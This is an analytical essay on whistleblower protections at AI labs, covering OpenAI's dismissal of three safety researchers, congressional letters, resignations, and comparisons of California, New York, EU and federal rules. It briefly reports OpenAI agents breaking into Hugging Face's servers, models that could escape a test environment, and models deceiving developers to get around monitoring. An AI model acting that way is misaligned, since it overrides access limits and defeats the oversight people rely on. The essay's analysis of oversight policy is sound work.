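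According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's records of the breach alongside METR. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing on model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

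OpenAI had reasons to worry about its secrets. On 1 September The Information, a news site, had published a story about a secret technique behind the company's Astra model. Police had also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers deny being the source of the story, and Korbak and colleagues argue that the story undermined their own effort to get companies to limit AI designs that people cannot monitor. Disappearing messages don't help either side's case much, because many people use them routinely for privacy, and they erase the evidence that could have shown what the researchers shared.

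The dispute is largely about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies". The three replied that the breach investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If they are right, there may have been no rule for Korbak to break when he spoke to METR. That argument helps Wang less, because any company would object to an employee reading an executive's email. Her defence is that she did it by accident.

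Koch (2026) emphasises the timing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord with the White House that committed companies to work with independent evaluators, the company fired a man whose job was to work with one. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of why the company fired him. A company can want outside evaluators and still object to a private channel it does not control.

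A comparison with other staff would be much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published one. If dozens of employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers and the company fired only three who had pressed for limits on its models, retaliation would be the more likely explanation. If it had also fired people in sales or engineering for similar chats, the company's account would look much stronger.

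Both sides may also be describing the same event. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". An AI lab cannot easily move a safety researcher it distrusts to less sensitive work, because the models that need checking are also its most valuable secrets.

The three warned that their dismissals were frightening colleagues into silence. They have a stake in that claim, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff since. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut off METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its work from inside the company.

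### The letters from Congress

On 29 October, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 19 other members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

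The members also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the members wrote.

As of early December, news outlets had reported neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the three. Earlier letters with such questions had put little pressure on companies. On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and asked for answers by 24 August. OpenAI answered a week late, and Congressman Casar noted that it had mainly pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that were already public. In *Casar responds OpenAI, Anthropic, demands greater transparency*, published by his office, he called both companies' unwillingness to answer "deeply concerning" and set a new deadline of 15 September.

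Democrats were in the minority in the House. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that minority members cannot call a hearing, issue a subpoena or compel a witness. The October letter contained no threat like the one to Thiokol's NASA contracts in 1986, so OpenAI had little to lose by ignoring it.

### People who resigned and then spoke

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different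 views on AI behind the same bill.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a restrictive agreement, because a private contract generally doesn't excuse anyone from complying.

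Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon told the council humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of advanced AI. No audit can confirm that forecast today. Coxon also said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and people no longer check it very carefully. An inspector with access to the labs could test that claim within weeks.

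Turner described trying to change a decision from inside. He sent Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, but Turner said Google signed the deal before the executives had finished their evaluation. Turner left in June.

These critics resigned from well-paid jobs, and probably gave up shares as well. Their employers did not fire them. A legislature later heard from them, and they may have been able to speak so bluntly because they had already left.

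### How AI work changes the risk

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a researcher whom two or three of them refuse to hire may have to leave that work. Ad Bos had the same problem in Dutch construction. But AI labs compete fiercely for staff, so one may hire a researcher who has criticized another. OpenAI reportedly fired Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks at the same time as Aschenbrenner, and Izmailov later worked at Anthropic.

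Safety researchers can also find work outside the labs. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misalignment, before he joined OpenAI, and Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. But several outside groups need the labs' permission to examine unreleased models, so they may hesitate to hire someone a lab has just accused of leaking, even if they think the accusation is false. Demand is probably also weaker for managers and policy staff than for researchers with rare technical skills.

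Equity gives employees more to lose in two ways. A contract like the one Kokotajlo refused puts at risk shares a person has already earned. Employees earn unvested shares gradually by staying and lose them if they leave for any reason, so a company can take them away by dismissing the person.

Suppose the mid-level employee from the earlier calculation, who would speak if a correction were worth $200,000 to them, also has $1.5 million in shares that will vest evenly over three years. Dismissal would cost them $1.6 million instead of $100,000, and the correction would have to be worth $1.7 million. After two years, only $500,000 of shares would remain unvested, and the correction would have to be worth $700,000. The employee therefore has a strong reason to wait, but the harm may occur before then. If the company grants new shares every year, waiting may never lower the figure much.

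Money from equity can also make it easier to speak out. An employee who has already sold $3 million of shares can afford a lawyer and several years without a salary, unlike most of the whistleblowers Kenny and Fotaki surveyed. The people best placed to speak may therefore be early employees who have already sold shares, rather than the recent recruits who run the tests.

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an employee had warned a government body beforehand that OpenAI's test environment could not contain its agents, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

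It is harder to show that a whistleblower was right about a future AI risk than about fraud. A fraud investigator can check an invoice, but a warning that a future model may escape human control might be sensible even if the disaster never happens. Claims about present facts, such as whether anyone monitored a test or whether a contract silenced staff, are much easier to confirm, and the best-confirmed AI warnings so far are of this kind.

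### The four conditions

No AI-lab case yet meets all four conditions.

| Person | Accurate | Received by an official body | Career loss | Caused by the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | On the exit agreement, yes; on future risks, unresolved | Yes, in 2026 | No | Left by choice |
| Aschenbrenner | In part | No, he told the board | Lost his post, then prospered | Disputed |
| Saunders | Not confirmed | Yes | Resigned before testifying | No |
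| Beiermeister | Not tested | No | Lost her post | Disputed |
| Two employees who warned about monitoring | Yes, in substance | No, they told executives | Unknown | Unknown |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | On monitoring, largely | Not before their dismissal | Lost their posts; too early to judge | Disputed |
| Coxon | Forecast unresolved | Yes | No | Left by choice |
| Robinson | Not confirmed | No | No | Left by choice |
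| Turner | Not confirmed | Yes | No | Left by choice |

The accuracy entry for Korbak, Balesni and Wang relies on OpenAI's own statements. The three warned that people are losing the ability to monitor the most advanced models, which depends partly on reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called that ability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Nobody has established what else the three told outsiders, or whether it was true.

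Two months is also too short to show that they have lost their careers. The whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied averaged more than a year between jobs, so it would not be unusual for all three to still be looking for work next summer.

The people who testified had already left their labs, and the people whom OpenAI fired had raised concerns with executives, the board or an outside evaluator. That could mean labs do not punish testimony, or that nobody with a job to lose has dared to testify. The public record doesn't show which is true. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for international work on ways to slow AI development, and there have been no reports of reprisals against them as a group. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than giving a committee evidence against one's own employer.

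Testimony from Korbak, Balesni or Wang next year might be accurate and important, but it would come too late to meet the fourth condition. A clearer test would need a current lab employee to testify about the lab under their own name, and an audit to confirm the testimony.

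## Rules and channels for future disclosures from AI labs

Whether a lab worker could safely give such testimony in December 2026 depends on where they work, what kind of contract they have and whom they tell. An invented case shows how much these details matter.

A contractor spends eight months testing an AI lab's new model, working directly for the lab under their own name. The tests show that a person with no technical training can get the model to break into hospital drug pumps. The contractor estimates that one attack could kill or seriously injure 30 patients. Releasing the model would break no law. The contractor tells the project manager, who answers that the release date will not change. Two weeks later the contractor describes the results to an aide of a legislator on a technology committee. The lab finds out and ends the contract for breach of confidentiality.

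### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to deal with it.

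The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

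The contractor fails all of these tests. The Act protects only employees, 30 casualties is below the threshold, and a person would be directing the attack. An aide to a state legislator is not a federal authority. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that even members of Congress may not count as one. Amendments in September 2025 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis published by the California State Assembly.

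A safety employee who knew of a large enough risk would still have to report it to the attorney general, not the legislator. The attorney general may pass the report to the Legislature, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers testimony to an official inquiry, but only if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of the law.

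SB 53 offers unusually quick help to the people it covers. A court can temporarily block retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. The employee also gets the same favourable burden of proof as US federal whistleblowers, and can recover legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

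The Act applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less. One model above the threshold brings a company under the Act, and the whistleblower rules then cover dangers from all its general-purpose models. But the rules would not apply to a lab that reached the frontier with less computing power.

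### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that removed these protections, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives individuals no right to sue over violations.

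It also leaves existing rights in place, including those under Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which would help the contractor more than any of the laws written for AI. Section 740, reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, covers independent contractors who are not themselves employers. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law was broken, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The permitted recipients include Congress, any state legislature, and any of their members or employees.

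A worker who approaches a public body on their own initiative must normally first tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, and two weeks might be too short. But the worker need not give notice if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act, and the project manager's answer is good evidence of that. The notice rule does not apply to someone who gives information to an inquiry already under way.

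The lab would say it ended the contract because the contractor breached confidentiality. Section 740 allows an employer to argue that it acted on grounds other than the protected report. The lab has no separate ground if the conversation with the aide was the only breach, but its defence would be much stronger if the contractor had also copied the model's code to a home computer.

The contractor has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement or compensation in its place, lost earnings, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the lab acted wilfully. The law also forbids employers from damaging a former worker's future employment, so it covers blacklisting.

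A contractor doing this work in Manhattan would therefore probably have a good case, while one doing it in San Francisco would not.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, self-employed contractors and suppliers' staff, as well as relatives who might suffer reprisals at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 lacks this protection for relatives, though spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

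In the contractor's case, ignoring the test results could be illegal in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A worker can report a breach inside the company, to a national authority, or to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Workers who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports brought no action or the danger is imminent.

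A legislator's aide is not normally one of these recipients, so the contractor would probably lose protection by reporting to one. They would be much more likely to be protected if they sent the same information to the AI Office. A person who reports through the proper route is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal the breach. Remedies depend on national law, though every member state must provide compensation and temporary relief. A contractor dismissed in California could use the reporting tool but would struggle to enforce those rights.

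### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (*S. 1792*) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who warn of a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

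LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss as recipients of protected disclosures, and reinstatement with double back pay as remedies. The bill would probably protect the conversation with the aide if the contractor's legislator sat in Congress, but it would not if the legislator sat in a state legislature.

The version of the bill published by the U.S. Congress forbids retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information, so a lab could still argue that breaking a confidentiality contract was not lawful. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to ban contracts that impede disclosure, like the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule. Such a ban would remove most of the doubt about whether a disclosure that broke a contract was protected.

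The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December, The Washington Sun reported.

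Federal law could also weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its whistleblower rules could lapse if the final wording covered them. A general employment law such as Section 740 would be less clearly covered.

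| Rule | Who has protection | Danger that counts | Recipients | Main remedy | The contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety employees | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Attorney general, federal authority, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, quick temporary order | Not protected |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | None | None | None for individuals | Not protected |
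| New York Section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators' staff | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages | Probably protected |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors, relatives | Breach of the AI Act | Internal channels, national authorities, AI Office, sometimes the public | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Probably not, because of the recipient |
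| Federal bill, not yet law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger, security weakness, breach of law | Congress, Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay | Protected if the legislator is in Congress |

### Company policies

Some labs make their own promises. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. That month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage safety criticism. A company can usually change such a promise, and a dismissed worker may be unable to enforce it.

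California's SB 53 offers a way to make these promises binding. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, including their internal governance practices, and to comply with it. A lab that promised in its framework not to retaliate against contractors could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of that promise. Only the attorney general could bring the case, and the contractor would not receive the money, but the penalty would give the lab a reason not to retaliate.

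SB 53 also requires these larger developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety employees. The company must update the reporting employee monthly and tell its directors about reports every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. Employees need only good faith to file a report, but if their identity comes out, they are protected from reprisal only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

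### What would protect the next person

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that pays rewards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. They suggest paying more than the SEC's usual 10–30% of the sanction because AI researchers may give up very lucrative careers. They would keep the reward below the full sanction because otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit.

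A reward of this kind makes up for lost income only if the fine is large. The largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be $300,000. The employee described earlier, with $1.5 million in unvested shares, would lose $1.6 million if dismissed. Our contractor reported a danger that broke no law, so there would be no fine and no reward.

An office could instead pay a fixed sum once its own engineers had confirmed a danger. Deciding what deserves payment without a court finding would be hard, because competent engineers can disagree about a future risk and a reward gives people a reason to exaggerate. Paying only when a report led to a specific change, such as a delayed release or a new safeguard, would reduce that problem, but it would leave out people whose accurate warnings were ignored. The office could be funded the way New York's RAISE Act funds its regulator,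 by charging large developers for the running costs.

Money may not be the main obstacle. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases had a moral motive and 27% had a financial one, though few could have received a reward. Doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged at least 40%. Beri and Baker therefore also recommend having enough staff to investigate tips and an advice service for people unsure whether what they have seen is a violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sift them are too few.

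Anonymity prevents reprisals only if the employer cannot guess the source. Suppose six people saw the drug pump results and two of them had objected in meetings. A manager who suspects those two has an even chance of picking the right one. LawAI points out that limiting a channel to safety staff makes guessing easier, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the source. Opening the channel to everyone, including contractors, would help. Where only two people know a fact, no channel can hide which of them reported it, so they need protection that still applies after they are identified.

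For many lab employees that means protecting their shares. Suppose a lab wrongly dismisses someone who earns $90,000 a year, and a court takes three years to rule on the case. The employee also loses $1.5 million in shares that would have vested over that time. Doubled back pay based on salary alone would be $540,000, about a million dollars less than the lost shares. If the law counted the shares as pay, the doubled award would be $3.54 million. A bill's definition of pay can therefore matter more than whether it doubles the award. A ban on cancelling vested shares, or on excluding critics from share sales, would address the threat that Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI.

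Neither remedy provides an income during those three years. Temporary reinstatement would, and AIWI wants the federal bill to let courts order it early, as California courts can. Many labs would refuse to give a distrusted researcher access to their models again, but a judge could order them to keep paying the person. A public fund could pay contractors during this time. Supporting 20 people for a year at $90,000 each would cost $1.8 million, and some of it would go to people who later turned out to be wrong. The EU Directive already allows member states to offer financial and psychological support.

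Limits on contracts address a different harm, where people stay silent instead of reporting. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop safety employees from reporting to the recipients on its list. A 2016 federal trade secrets law also protects workers, including contractors, who confidentially tell officials a trade secret to report a suspected violation of the law. The contractor can't use this law because releasing the model was legal. A better rule would let people tell officials about a serious danger even if it breaks no law.

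The legislature that hears a witness could do several of these things without a new statute. The aide could have warned the contractor that their state's law did not protect the conversation, and suggested a recipient it did cover. A committee could ask the lab for the records of many tests, so that the contractor was not its only visible source, and issue a subpoena to get around the confidentiality agreement. After the hearing, staff could check on the witness's job at six, 12 and 24 months and ask the employer to explain any change. These checks would cost almost nothing and would produce the list of witnesses and outcomes that researchers lack. Their effect would depend on whether the committee's majority was willing to issue a subpoena or threaten to withdraw a contract when the employer's explanation was unsatisfactory.

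### Reports that companies must make themselves

When a lab has to report its own accidents, insiders have less to reveal. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send regulators regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

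The definitions leave out many incidents because most require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, so the company may not have had to report it under SB 53. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. A duty to report near misses would have covered both incidents.

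Reporting duties also widen the protection for whistleblowers. Once a company has to report an incident, hiding it is illegal, and any California employee who tells the authorities is protected. The same applies when a lab makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An employee might therefore be protected for showing that the company lied about a danger, even if warning about the danger itself would not be protected.

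### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can find problems without an employee having to accuse anyone. New York's original law required an annual independent audit, but the 2026 amendments dropped that requirement, so the current arrangements are voluntary. The companies' promise in the White House accord of September 2026 to use outside evaluators is also voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

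In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay matters most just before a release, when a warning could still change the decision.

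These evaluators have an important advantage over the contractor, because the lab does not pay their salaries and cannot end their careers by dismissing them. If one of METR's six staff had seen the drug pump results, METR could have published the finding under its own name. But evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners. They are there by agreement and may lose access when the agreement ends, so those who depend on access to a few labs have a reason to be careful about offending them. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

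Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. Whatever the true reason, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in a dispute over outside contacts may make others wary of answering an evaluator's questions. An agreement could reduce that fear by letting staff tell evaluators anything within the agreed scope and requiring the lab to raise suspected leaks with the evaluator before disciplining the employee.

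Redactions need a check because a lab could remove an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential. California already requires developers to describe and justify each redaction in the safety documents they publish, as far as security allows, and to keep the full text for five years. If evaluators' reports followed the same rule and a regulator could read the full version, a lab would find it much harder to misuse redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require evaluators inside frontier labs. Such a law could set these terms for every company.

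### The companies' case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to control information. A stolen model could help a hostile government or a criminal, and a document describing why a model is dangerous may also show how to misuse it. A short description of a new training method can save a competitor months of work. Employees who leak may choose the documents that make the company look worst, and the company may be unable to respond without revealing more secrets. If staff expect their messages to appear in the press, they may stop writing down doubts that colleagues need to read.

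These arguments are much stronger against publishing technical details than against telling an official that a danger exists. The contractor could tell the aide that the model can break into drug pumps, and name the test that proves it, without handing over the instructions. A regulator could then obtain the details securely. It is rarely a trade secret whether anyone was monitoring a test or whether a manager ignored a warning.

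Official channels also address much of the complaint that leaks are selective, because an investigator can request the remaining documents and hear the company's side. Evaluators with broad access can do this even faster. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, which reduces the risk that a competitor will read them.

The companies still have reason to worry about who receives disclosures. A legislator's office may have poor computer security and political reasons to leak, and LawAI found that California's external channels have no specific confidentiality requirements. These risks are a much better reason to give committees secure systems and technical staff than to let a lab dismiss someone for telling a committee that patients could die.
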